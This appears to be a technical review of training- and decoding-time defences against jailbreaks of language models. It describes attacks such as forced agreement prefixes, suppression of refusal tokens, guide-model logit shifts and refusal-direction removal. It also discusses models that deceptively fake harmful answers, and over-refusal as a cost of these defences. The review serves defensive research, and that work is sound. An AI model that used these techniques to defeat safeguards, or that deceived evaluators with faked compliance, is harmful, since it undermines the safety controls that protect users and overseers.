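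Zhao and colleagues tested RR and TAR as published instead of retraining them on the same data, so their results are not directly comparable. RR's developers included XSTest in the data meant to preserve harmless behaviour, which makes its over-refusal result hard to compare. TAR's developers used none of the evaluation datasets, and the tested version was aimed at biology. Its result of 53.6% after a prefix is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with similar training data. RR had by far the lowest ASR in the multi-turn test, so the prefix results alone give an incomplete ranking.

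W-DOOR refused about eleven more of the 350 XSTest questions than the original model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that randomly cut prefixes sometimes end before anything harmful appears, so the model learns to refuse after harmless beginnings. A developer could reduce this by checking where the harm starts in each answer. Longer training often reduced over-refusal too, while most of the gain in robustness came in the first of ten passes through the data. The XSTest rates are useful only for comparisons within the paper. The original Gemma-2-2B refused 42.2% of the questions there, three times the rate Zhang and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B, so the two papers may count refusals differently.

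The paper also tested two attacks that use optimised prompts, GCG and AutoDAN. They succeeded 31% and 20% of the time on the original model, and each succeeded around 9% of the time after W-DOOR training. But the researchers optimised these prompts against the original model and reused them, so the prompts were not adapted to the defence. No test used a guide model or changed the sampling settings, so the paper does not measure DOOR's resistance to the strongest decoding-time jailbreak.

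### Which positions carry refusal

Prefix training uses prefixes of random length, but some positions may matter more than others. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. He forced the model to open with a short phrase of agreement, which reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. He then changed the model's internal state at chosen positions in the reply by adding the direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests.

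| Positions with the added signal | Refusals restored |
|---|---|
| First position only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

An early stretch of several tokens was thus enough, but the first token alone was not. This agrees with the finding that forcing one word of agreement often fails to produce a harmful answer. The "second half" still comes early in the response, because the window covered only the forced opening and 18 generated tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training at position 50 or 100 helps, which matters because attackers can supply prefixes that long. Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and this comparison of positions used one small model. The result supports giving early positions plenty of training examples, but not limiting training to them.

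### When text is not written left to right

Ordinary language models choose tokens in the order they appear in the text, but diffusion language models can choose them in a different order. They start with a reply made up of blanks, predict all positions at once and fix some of the tokens at each step. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, by placing a phrase of agreement at different points in a 128-token reply before the first step. The table gives the ASR for the safety-trained versions.

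| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One quarter in | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters in | 29.7% | 5.1% |

Replies were most sensitive to phrases placed at the start, but in LLaDA a phrase fixed early in decoding had a large effect even when it was near the end of the reply. In Dream, the effect depended much more on the phrase's position, so the importance of timing varies between models.

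Most unsafe replies showed signs of refusal during decoding. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal token was at some step the most likely choice at one of the first 16 positions, but the model fixed such a token in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of safe replies. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the decoding procedure to fix refusal tokens that stay likely for three consecutive steps. This lowered the ASR in most tests without retraining, but an attacker who controls decoding can undo the change. A defence in the weights would need training examples with harmful fragments anywhere in a partly blank reply, because the harmful text these models start from need not come first in the reply.

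## Training a harmless answer in place of a refusal

Training on harmful prefixes teaches a model to refuse later in its reply, but an attacker who controls decoding can interfere with those later refusals too. Refusals use a fairly small vocabulary, so the attacker can lower the logits of typical refusal words at every step. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model to give a harmless answer on the same topic instead. If asked how to steal from a museum, for example, the model would explain how museums protect their collections.

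If a model is trained to give a harmless answer instead of a refusal, an attacker can't block every such answer with a fixed list of words, because the words depend on the topic. Defenders have a similar problem with harmful answers, since no dataset can list every wording of them.

### The data and the loss

Rachidy and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 100 harmful instructions in MaliciousInstruct as a harmless question on the same topic. They also collected 34 stock openings that signal agreement. For every combination of instruction and opening, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct write two answers starting with that opening, one to the harmless question and one to the original instruction. This produced 3,400 triplets, each with a harmful instruction $q$, a harmless answer $y^d$ and a harmful answer $y^h$. They trained on 2,890 of them.

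The loss is contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed for machine translation. They wanted a model to learn from good translations and also to avoid ones that were nearly right. CPO drops DPO's reference model, which saves memory and computing time, and adds a likelihood term, the ordinary training loss on the preferred answer. If $D = \ln P_\theta(y^d\mid q) - \ln P_\theta(y^h\mid q)$ is the gap between the two answers, the loss is

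$$L_{\text{CPO}} = \ln\left(1+e^{-\beta D}\right) - \lambda \ln P_\theta(y^d\mid q).$$

A step of descent moves the weights along

$$-\nabla L_{\text{CPO}} = (\lambda + w)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y^d\mid q) - w\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y^h\mid q), \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta D}}.$$

The preference term contributes $w$, which cannot exceed $\beta$. Rachidy and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 and $\lambda$ to 2, so the likelihood term pushes the harmless answer up at least six times as strongly as the preference term does. The difference was probably much larger for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-7B, for which they report that $\beta D$ averaged about 7 and about 11 near the start of training. At a value of 7, $w$ is below 0.0003, so for a typical pair these two models were learning almost entirely from the likelihood term. Mistral-7B started at about −33, where $w$ is close to its maximum of 0.3.

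### Results under one fixed attack

Rachidy and colleagues tested the defence on AdvBench with a single attack, which forces the reply to open with a phrase of agreement and suppresses refusal-related tokens throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply contained harmful content. For comparison, they repeated Qi and colleagues' harmful-prefix training on Llama 2, using the published code and data. The table gives the average ASR over three runs.

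| Model | No added defence | Harmful-prefix training | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

The result for harmful-prefix training supports the argument against relying on refusals. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, the same training cut the ASR to between 2.8% and 4.5% when an attacker only supplied a harmful prefix. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but the gap is so wide that suppressing refusal words probably accounts for much of it.

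The comparison between the two defences is less fair. The attack's opening promises a numbered guide, and the deflection models were trained on openings that include almost the same phrase. Qi and colleagues' model was trained on far fewer safety examples, with prefixes taken from harmful answers instead of a list of stock phrases. Some of the 24-point advantage on Llama 2 could therefore come from the match between training and test. A better test would force openings unlike the 34 templates, or let the harmful answer run for a few sentences first.

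Deflection carried over to a separate collection of requests, which is encouraging given that the training data covered only 100 instructions. But the attack still succeeded on more than a third of the requests to Llama 2.

### What the likelihood term may explain

When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on the same triplets, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% after CPO. The gap between the two answers widened steadily during training with both methods, so it was a poor predictor of how well the model would resist the attack.

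The likelihood term may explain this. Like a refusal loss, it raises the wanted answer's probability and takes probability from every other continuation, including harmful wordings that aren't in the data. DPO, by contrast, can succeed just by making the harmful answer in the data less likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern on reasoning tasks, where late in DPO training the rejected answers' score fell sharply while the preferred answers' score stopped growing. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), the preferred answers to school mathematics problems became less likely under DPO, but not when the loss included a likelihood term.

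The triplets might also be unusually hard for DPO, since the answers in each pair share an opening and a topic. DPO tends to make the preferred answer less likely when the two answers are similar, as the analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) supports, and that may happen here. But shared wording alone doesn't show that the answers are similar in the relevant way. Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers predicted which pairs caused the problem, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not.

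CPO's lack of a reference model could also matter. DPO measures probabilities relative to its reference model, so its push towards the harmless answer can fade while the harmful answer is still more likely. CPO uses the actual probabilities and keeps pushing until the harmless answer is more likely. Rachidy and colleagues changed both parts of the loss at once and tested only one model. They also trained DPO with the same configuration as CPO, which may not have suited DPO. Separating the explanations would require testing DPO with an added likelihood term, and the likelihood term alone. If the likelihood term alone worked equally well, developers wouldn't need the harmful answers.

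### Fewer open refusals

A deflecting model should ideally still refuse openly when nobody interferes with decoding. Rachidy and colleagues tested for this by sending the AdvBench requests without an attack and searching the replies for refusal words.

| Model | Harmful replies, before and after | Replies with refusal words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0%, 1.5% | 99.6%, 98.0% |
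| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.2%, 0.0% | 95.8%, 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.2%, 0.4% | 93.3%, 92.1% |

The word search overstates refusals. For the original Mistral model, the percentage of replies with refusal words and the percentage judged harmful add up to more than 129%, so at least 29% of replies were both. The drop on Llama-3.2-3B is still informative. After training, about one reply in seven had no refusal words, yet the judge found none of the replies harmful, so the model apparently deflected some requests instead of refusing them openly.

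The loss may cause this. Both answers in a triplet start with the same opening $o$, so each log-probability is the sum of a part for the opening and a part for the rest of the answer. In the gap $D$, the parts for the opening cancel:

$$D = \ln P_\theta(\text{rest of } y^d\mid q,o) - \ln P_\theta(\text{rest of } y^h\mid q,o).$$

The preference term therefore doesn't train the opening directly, but the likelihood term trains the model to begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing. The defence doesn't need this, because the attacker supplies the opening. A developer could leave the opening's tokens out of the likelihood term, as Qi and colleagues do with the harmful prefix, and also train the model to refuse harmful requests that come without a forced opening.

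The effect on general abilities looks small. Accuracy fell by one or two points on a 100-question version of MMLU and rose by two to six on a similar version of TruthfulQA. Changes on short mathematics and common-sense tests were also minor, though tests of this size can miss modest losses. These tests also don't measure the equivalent of over-refusal, where a model is asked a harmless question that sounds dangerous and answers a different one. Training doesn't directly discourage this, because the triplets contain only harmful instructions and the objective has no retain loss. Users might also find a substituted answer harder to notice than a refusal.

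### Whether the reply is honest

A reply that agrees to help and then answers a different question can mislead the person who asked. This matters little during an attack, because the attacker has forced the model to agree and blocked the words it would need in order to refuse, but it matters more in ordinary use, where the model could have refused.

Anthropic's guidelines for its own models would rule out covert deflection. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) allow Claude to decline without giving reasons, but they want it to be open about not helping. They describe this as the stance of a "transparent conscientious objector" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

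*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines a more deceptive behaviour, in which models answer harmful requests with instructions that look real but contain deliberate errors. Many of the more than 80 models tested often faked an answer when given an explicit choice between faking, refusing and complying. Such answers fooled all eight automatic judges in the study.

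Fake answers can also protect a model, because an attacker who refines an attack automatically no longer gets refusals that show which attempts failed. In one test, researchers instructed Qwen3-32B to fake its answers and ran an automated prompt attack on it. The attack quickly produced replies that a judge scored as harmful, but a classifier using the model's internal state identified 96% of them as fake. The researchers still advise developers against encouraging this behaviour, because the dishonesty could spread to other subjects and may confuse attackers only for a while.

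Deflection as Rachidy and colleagues designed it is milder, since the answer can be accurate and misleads only about which question it addresses. It should also be easier to judge, because an evaluator can tell museum security advice from a theft plan without checking technical details. But some models trained to sound compliant may learn to fake the content as well, and a high ASR would then no longer prove that the replies are dangerous. A developer could avoid most of the honesty problem by training the model to state which question it is answering.

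### How safe completions differ

OpenAI also trains models to give harmless help where they might once have refused, but for a different reason. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, wanted to handle requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as detailed questions about biology or fireworks. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess the user's intent, and may reveal everything if the wording seems innocent. With safe completions, training judges the answer instead. The reward in reinforcement learning is

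$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. If a full answer would be unsafe, the model can still earn a high reward by openly declining and offering safe alternatives, or by giving general information without operational detail.

In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The remaining unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. On biology-related prompts, automatic grading put 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% for the older, refusal-trained o3. These two models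 differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement.

Safe completions are meant for users who could accept a partial answer, while deflection is meant for attackers who have disabled refusals. The OpenAI method also counts a transparent refusal as helpful, whereas the deflection data reward an answer that seems to comply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal and steers the model to add explanations and constructive alternatives. Yuan and colleagues tested ordinary ChatGPT prompts and didn't manipulate logits, so their results don't show whether safe completions would survive a decoding-time jailbreak.

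### Whether a guide model could bring the harmful answer back

Suppressing refusal words is a crude attack because it doesn't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one on the same topic. A guide model could make that distinction, but Rachidy and colleagues did not test one, so the following argument is not based on measurements.

If all requests were equally hard and a single choice after the opening decided whether the answer was harmful, the defended models' margins under the fixed attack would be about 2.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.9 for Mistral and 0.6 for Llama 2, with the harmless answer counted in place of a refusal. A further shift of 5 towards harmful content would raise the ASR to between 93% and 99%.

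It is less clear whether an ordinary pair of guide models would supply such a shift. After an agreeing opening, a small model with standard safety training tends to continue much like an unsafe one, so the difference between their predictions may give little information about which content is harmful. The two would differ more if the safe small model had also learned to deflect, as it would if a developer applied this defence to a whole family of models.

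The training data also contain no examples of a reply returning to safe content after harmful content has begun, because the harmless answer directly follows the opening in every triplet. A strong shift over the first few tokens after the opening might therefore get past the defence. To address this, developers could combine deflection with harmful-prefix training, using examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then turns to a harmless answer without relying on refusal words.

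## Defences that keep adapting: simulated attackers in training and updates in use

The defences described so far learn from examples that researchers prepared before training, but an attacker can study the finished model and respond to it. Adaptive defences try to address this problem in two ways. Some include a simulated attacker in training, whose attacks ideally change as the model improves. Others keep changing after release, while people use the model.

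### An attacker inside the training loop

Training against a simulated attacker has a standard form, the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{a\in A} L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta, a) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right].$$

$A$ is the set of attacks that the simulated attacker may use, $L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta,a)$ is the refusal loss under attack $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. In practice, the developer alternates between searching $A$ for an attack under which the current model has a high refusal loss and taking a descent step on the weights under that attack. The developer repeats the search after each step because a different attack may then work best.

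The choice of $A$ determines what the model learns, because the gradient comes only from attacks that the search can return. If $A$ contains only plain harmful requests, the objective amounts to ordinary refusal training. If it contains only jailbreak prompts, the model isn't directly trained to refuse under shifted logits, so any protection against them has to generalise from training on those prompts.

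$A$ can also be too large. If the attacker may shift the logits by any amount, the worst loss is infinite whatever the weights are, and the gradient on the refusal's logit never fades. Training then has no stopping point, the same problem as with plain ascent, so the developer has to limit the strength of the simulated attacks.

The search for attacks is another weak point. Nobody can try every jailbreak prompt, so a low training loss may only mean that the search missed the ones that work.

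### Refreshing the attacks from the current model

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, first investigated why defences based on unlearning still fail. They examined a model defended with Eraser, an earlier method that uses gradient ascent and a retain loss. In the middle layers, the neurons that mattered most for successful jailbreaks overlapped little with those that mattered for plain harmful requests, but the two kinds of processing converged in the later layers. Training on plain harmful requests had apparently left other routes to the same answers.

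Their simulated attacker is a store of about 200 jailbreak prompts, built from 50 AdvBench requests. In each round, they draw prompts from the store and compute the current model's refusal loss on them. They discard prompts with a loss below 0.5, keep the rest, and reword them to produce new ones.

They then score each connection in the feedforward layers by how much it contributes to the logit of a typical agreeing word, minus its contribution on harmless text. Only the highest-scoring connections receive the safety update, which lowers the refusal loss and moves the model's internal representation towards one associated with safe behaviour. The retain loss acts on all the weights.

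The table compares the method with the original models and Eraser. For each model, the first two tests measure ASR, and the third measures the refusal rate on harmless questions.

| Model | Test | Original | Eraser | JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Changed sampling settings | 19.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mixed jailbreak prompts | 21.2% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | XSTest refusals | 28.8% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
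| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Changed sampling settings | 17.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mixed jailbreak prompts | 16.4% | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | XSTest refusals | 3.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The sampling results matter most here because the store contained only prompts, so the defence also protected against an attack outside the chosen set. But the attack seems to have been weak. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 84.3% with changed sampling settings on the same model and benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, before they trained the model. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 questions, so the difference between Eraser and JPU on Llama 2 is six replies.

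The mixed prompts are closer to the training data because they use the same 50 requests, and five of the six attack methods that produced them also produced prompts for the store. Even so, the ASR on Llama 3 fell by only about a quarter.

Refreshing the attacks helped. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on fixed stores of one, two or three types of attack, and the version trained on refreshed attacks had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than all three.

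The method discards a prompt once its refusal loss reaches 0.5, which limits what it can do against shifted logits. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the refusal, since $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61. If the loss covers the whole refusal and no other refusal is likely, the margin is only about 0.4. Training may carry many prompts well past this threshold, but a developer who wants wide margins would need a much lower one.

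Wang and colleagues don't report how long training took. They limit the computation needed for tracing by following a single output token instead of the whole vocabulary, but each round still requires extra passes through the model to score the prompts and find the connections. They acknowledge that the store covers mainly prompts and suggest adding other kinds of attack.

### Simulating a jailbreak inside the model

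A developer can also skip the search for prompts and put the model directly into the state that a successful jailbreak would produce. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with DeepRefusal, which they present in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The method relies on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's internal representations largely controls whether it refuses. To find the direction, Xie and colleagues subtract the average representation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. Different layers and positions give different candidates, so they test these and keep the one that best switches refusal on and off.

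During training, they remove this direction at random places. If $h$ is the representation at some layer and token position and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, the model continues with

$$h' = h - Q\,M\,(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

$Q$ is 1 with probability $p$ for each layer, $M$ is 1 with probability $p$ for each token at that layer, and both are 0 otherwise. With $p$ set to 0.5, training removes the direction from a quarter of the representations on average. The model must still produce the refusal, including after harmful prefixes of 20 to 25 tokens. This training minimises the average loss over random attacks rather than the loss under the worst one, so it doesn't need an inner search for the worst attack.

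The results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much the choice of simulated attacks matters. Xie and colleagues trained the model with harmful prefixes only, with removal of the refusal direction only, and with both. The columns give the attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker supplies a harmful prefix, removes the refusal direction or adds an optimised suffix (GCG).

| Training | Harmful prefix | Direction removed | GCG |
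|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% | 24.0% |
| Harmful prefixes only | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% |
| Removal only | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Training against each simulated attack protected the model well against the real version of that attack but hardly at all against the other. Only the model trained against both resisted GCG, which was not used in training.

The protection was less complete on other models. On Mistral-7B, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time. On Llama 2, removing the direction measured in the original model no longer worked at all, but removing a direction measured again in the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The training had evidently taught Llama 2 to refuse partly through a different direction, which an attacker with access to the weights could also find.

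More frequent removal also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Over-refusal on Llama 3 rose from 20.0% at $p = 0$ to 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$. These over-refusal rates may be too low, since the test questions came from the same two collections as 500 of the training examples. At $p = 0.3$, the removal attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, so lower values of $p$ were not a good compromise.

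The method's other drawbacks are small. Training took about 45 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on the same data had already lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.27.

DeepRefusal comes closer to a logit shift than training on prompts does. Since the logit of token $i$ is $W_i\cdot x$, removing the direction from the final representation $x$ changes it by

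$$\Delta z_i = -(W_i\cdot\hat r)(\hat r\cdot x).$$

Removing the refusal signal shifts the logits, but only by a limited amount, because removal can only cancel the signal already present in $x$. An attacker who intervenes at the decoding step can keep shifting the logits after that signal is gone. Training against removal therefore prepares a model for one particular shift of moderate strength. Whether the protection extends to attacks that use a guide model is an open question.

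### Perturbing representations and weights

In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) present PRISM, a method that simulates two attackers, one that disturbs the model's internal representations and one that changes its weights.

One defence simulates an attacker in representation space, but only while training a probe, a small classifier that separates harmful from harmless content using the representations at one layer. The simulated attack shifts each representation slightly in the direction that most increases the probe's loss, and the probe trains on both the original and the shifted version. The probe is then frozen, and the language model is trained until the probe classifies the model's representations of harmful examples as harmless.

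That target is puzzling because Yan and colleagues describe successful jailbreaks as moving a harmful prompt's representation towards those of harmless prompts, and this training moves it in the same direction. The other part of the loss, an NPO penalty, presumably suppresses the harmful answers.

The second attacker may change the weights by any $\delta$ up to a length $\rho$. For small changes, the loss rises fastest along its gradient, so the worst change is $\delta = \rho\,\nabla\ell/\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert$. Substituting this gives

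$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell(\theta+\delta)\approx \ell(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert.$$

Training thus favours weights around which the loss is flat, so that an attacker who retrains the model has to move them further to undo the defence. To protect other abilities, Yan and colleagues also remove from each safety gradient $g_f$ the part that lies along the gradient $g_r$ of the retain loss:

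$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

A small step along what remains leaves the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation.

The gains against jailbreaks were small, at least on Llama-2-7B. The ASR fell from about 38% to 29% with 15-token harmful prefixes and to 28% with 20-token ones. For multi-turn attacks it fell from 24.2% to 19.6%, and the DOOR model did slightly better, at 18.8%. For AutoDAN it fell from 17.8% to zero, but plain NPO achieved the same. After training with either method, the model refused every question in XSTest, so the AutoDAN results may only reflect a tendency to refuse almost anything that looks risky. The original model already refused 87.8% of the XSTest questions, far more than Llama 2 chat models do in other papers, so Yan and colleagues may count refusals differently.

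Resistance to retraining was also mixed. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, 100 steps of retraining restored much less of the exact wording than it did with NPO (scores of 6.8 and 20.6), but almost as much knowledge of the content (33.0 and 34.1). Each training step took 11.2 seconds, compared with 6.5 for NPO and 4.3 for plain gradient ascent.

Neither attacker resembles a logit shift. The weak results on harmful prefixes also suggest that PRISM does little to protect later positions in a reply, where a defence against a guide model needs more margin.

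### Putting the logit shift into the loss

If the simulated attack determines what a model learns, a developer worried about shifted logits could simulate logit shifts during training. The method below is a proposal, and its numbers are calculated for a single position, not measured.

Let $z_\theta$ be the model's logits after a harmful request, with or without a harmful prefix. Let $d$ be the shift from a frozen pair of guide models and $s$ its strength. The loss is the ordinary refusal loss, computed after the attack:

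$$L_{\text{shift}} = -\ln\left[\operatorname{softmax}(z_\theta + s\,d)\right]_{\text{refusal}}.$$

When a model refuses 99% of the time, ordinary training has almost stopped, because the gradient on the refusal's logit is one minus the probability of refusing, or 0.01. Shifting this logit by 8 towards complying lowers the same model's refusal rate to about 3%, so the gradient rises to 0.97 and training continues at nearly full strength. The gradient falls back to 0.01 only when the model refuses 99% of the time under the shift, which requires a logit of 12.6 before the shift.

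The saving in training time could be large. Suppose there are only two options, and each step raises the refusal's logit and lowers the complying one in proportion to the gradient. If the shift lowers the margin by $s$, widening it from $m_0$ to $m_1$ takes

$$\frac12\left[(m_1-m_0)+e^{m_1-s}-e^{m_0-s}\right]$$

units of training. Going from 4.6 to 12.6 takes about 147,500 units without a shift and about 54 with a shift of 8. Real optimisers partly compensate for small gradients, so the true ratio would be much smaller, but ordinary refusal training is clearly a slow way to widen a margin that is already positive.

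The inner search is also simple. For a given guide, a stronger shift towards complying always raises the loss, so the worst case is at the maximum strength allowed, and the developer only has to compare guides at that strength. The maximum should be roughly the strength at which the large model no longer makes the answers more harmful than the guide's own.

If the guides and the training texts don't change, the developer can compute the shifts once and store them. Otherwise, two small models have to run during training. The retain loss should use the ordinary, unshifted logits, since these determine what normal users see.

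Over-refusal is probably the biggest risk. Suppose training widens the margin on harmful requests by 8, and a quarter of that increase carries over to harmless requests that resemble them. If the model used to refuse one of these harmless requests 1% of the time, it would now refuse it about 7% of the time. Over-refusal increased with DeepRefusal, which suggests that such spillover happens when the simulated attack is strong.

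The model might also overfit to one guide. Each step lowers tokens in proportion to their probability under the attack, so it mainly lowers the wording that this guide makes likely. In the example above, a small step widens the gap between the refusal and that wording by 1.94 times the step size. The gap between the refusal and a harmful wording that the guide leaves unlikely widens by only 0.97 times the step size, because only the refusal's logit moves. About half of the gain therefore carries over to a guide that makes the other wording likely. Training with several guides would help, and the final test needs at least one guide not used in training.

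The model could withstand a shift of fixed size $s$ by making all its logits larger. An attacker can reverse this with a higher temperature, because dividing the logits by $T$ before the shift reduces the remaining margin from $m - s$ to $m/T - s$. The training attacks should therefore combine shifts with changes of temperature. If the larger logits spread to ordinary text, they would make the model's writing more repetitive. A developer can check for this by comparing the variety of the model's harmless answers before and after training.

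### Retraining the model while people use it

A provider that hosts a model can also respond to attacks as they arrive. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, TIM, that turns each jailbreak it detects into a training example.

TIM's first step is to detect harmful answers. It adds a specially trained token to the end of the model's answer, and a small classifier uses the model's internal state at that token to classify the answer as harmful or not. For a 2,000-token text, detection takes about a thousandth of the time needed to generate the text.

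When the classifier detects a jailbreak, TIM stores the request with a refusal in a memory and takes a training step on the pair. This step changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, in the model's last 15 blocks of layers. The classifier takes its input from an earlier layer, so these updates don't affect it. Each step also includes a batch of ordinary questions and answers, to keep the model from refusing everything. TIM also uses the detected examples to retrain the classifier.

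Yu and colleagues tested TIM on a stream of requests, half of which were jailbreaks. The ASR of a text attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers fell from 99.2% to 2.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 94.3% to 1.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the second half of the stream, the ASR was zero on both models. The classifier caught only 40% of the jailbreaks on Llama 3, but that was enough to produce this drop. Training took up 12% of the processing time, and the average request took less time than without TIM because refusals are short.

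The published procedure still returns an answer to the user after flagging it, so the first few attacks succeed. The results also come from long runs of the same kind of attack, which may teach the model to recognise a format instead of harmful content. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on one image-based attack, froze it and tested it on a more elaborate one, the second attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time, so TIM would have to learn that attack separately.

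TIM's evaluation also counted any reply without a stock refusal opening as a successful attack. TIM trains the model to produce refusals, so this measure mostly shows whether the model learned to refuse. The evaluation did not include models of 70 billion parameters or more.

A decoding-time jailbreak would pose a different problem for TIM, because the harmful request can be ordinary and the model may already refuse it 99% of the time when nobody shifts its logits. If TIM detected the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse the request, the gradient on the refusal's logit would be only 0.01, and the model would learn almost nothing from the attack. A provider that lets customers change logits or sampling settings would have to record those changes and reapply them during the update, which would combine TIM with the shifted loss.

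### Intervening during decoding

A provider can also leave the weights alone and intervene during decoding. An early example is Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, who use the same principle as a guide-model attack, but in the opposite direction. They fine-tune a copy of the model, the expert, on refusals of 36 harmful requests. During decoding, they mix the two models' probabilities for each token:

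$$P = p_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{original}}).$$

The new probabilities cover only tokens that rank high in both models. When $\alpha$ is 1, the expert's probabilities determine the choice among these tokens, and a larger value exaggerates the difference between the models. Both models tend to answer harmless requests, so mixing them should change the output little in those cases.

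Xu and colleagues apply the mixture only to the first few tokens, because using it throughout would slow the model down and make it too cautious. They report lower attack success rates against six jailbreaks on five models. But the method strengthens refusal at the positions where ordinary safety training is already strongest, and does not help once a harmful answer has begun.

Any-Depth Alignment, the method that inserts the marker for the model's turn partway through a reply, covers those later positions. One version lets the model write up to 20 more tokens after the marker and stops the reply if they contain a refusal. This version needs no additional training. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after harmful prefixes of up to 500 tokens, whereas without it the rate was below 25% after only 100 tokens. It depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse,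 and it did worse on DeepSeek's models.

The other version reads the internal state at the marker with a linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on harmful and harmless conversations, and it told them apart with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples. A classifier that read the last token of the answer did worse on every model family they tested. Evidence of harm seems to build up as the reply goes on, but the marker makes it much easier to detect.

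The check is fast because it reuses computations the model has already made for the reply. It took about 25 milliseconds at any reply length, whereas a separate safety model took nearly 500 for a 10,000-token reply. It was also more robust to changes in the weights than augmented refusal training. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the refusal rate of a Gemma-2-9B model with augmented refusal training fell from 90% to 10% on 100-token prefixes. With the classifier, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

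The classifier stopped only 0.4% of harmless XSTest replies on Gemma, but the original model already refused 14.0% of the time on that test, and adding the classifier doesn't remove those refusals.

In principle, the classifier should also work against shifted logits, because the attack changes the logits after the model has computed its internal state, and the classifier judges the resulting text. The version that waits for a refusal is more vulnerable, because the attacker's shift could also suppress the refusal in the extra tokens unless the provider generates them without the shift. Zhang and colleagues tested harmful prefixes, jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning, but not shifted logits, so these predictions still need testing.

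### Where protection in use breaks down

TIM trains the model to refuse requests similar to those its classifier detects, so false detections can teach it to refuse harmless requests. Yu and colleagues tested a variant whose classifier was affected by the model's own updates. It misclassified more ordinary requests as attacks, and over-refusal in one test reached 10.7%, compared with 2.3% for the full system. Someone who deliberately sent harmless requests that fool the classifier might cause the same problem for everyone who shares the updated model. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) warns more generally that training a model during use can weaken its safeguards. A provider can reduce these risks by reviewing detected requests before training on them and testing each update before release, but this slows the defence's response.

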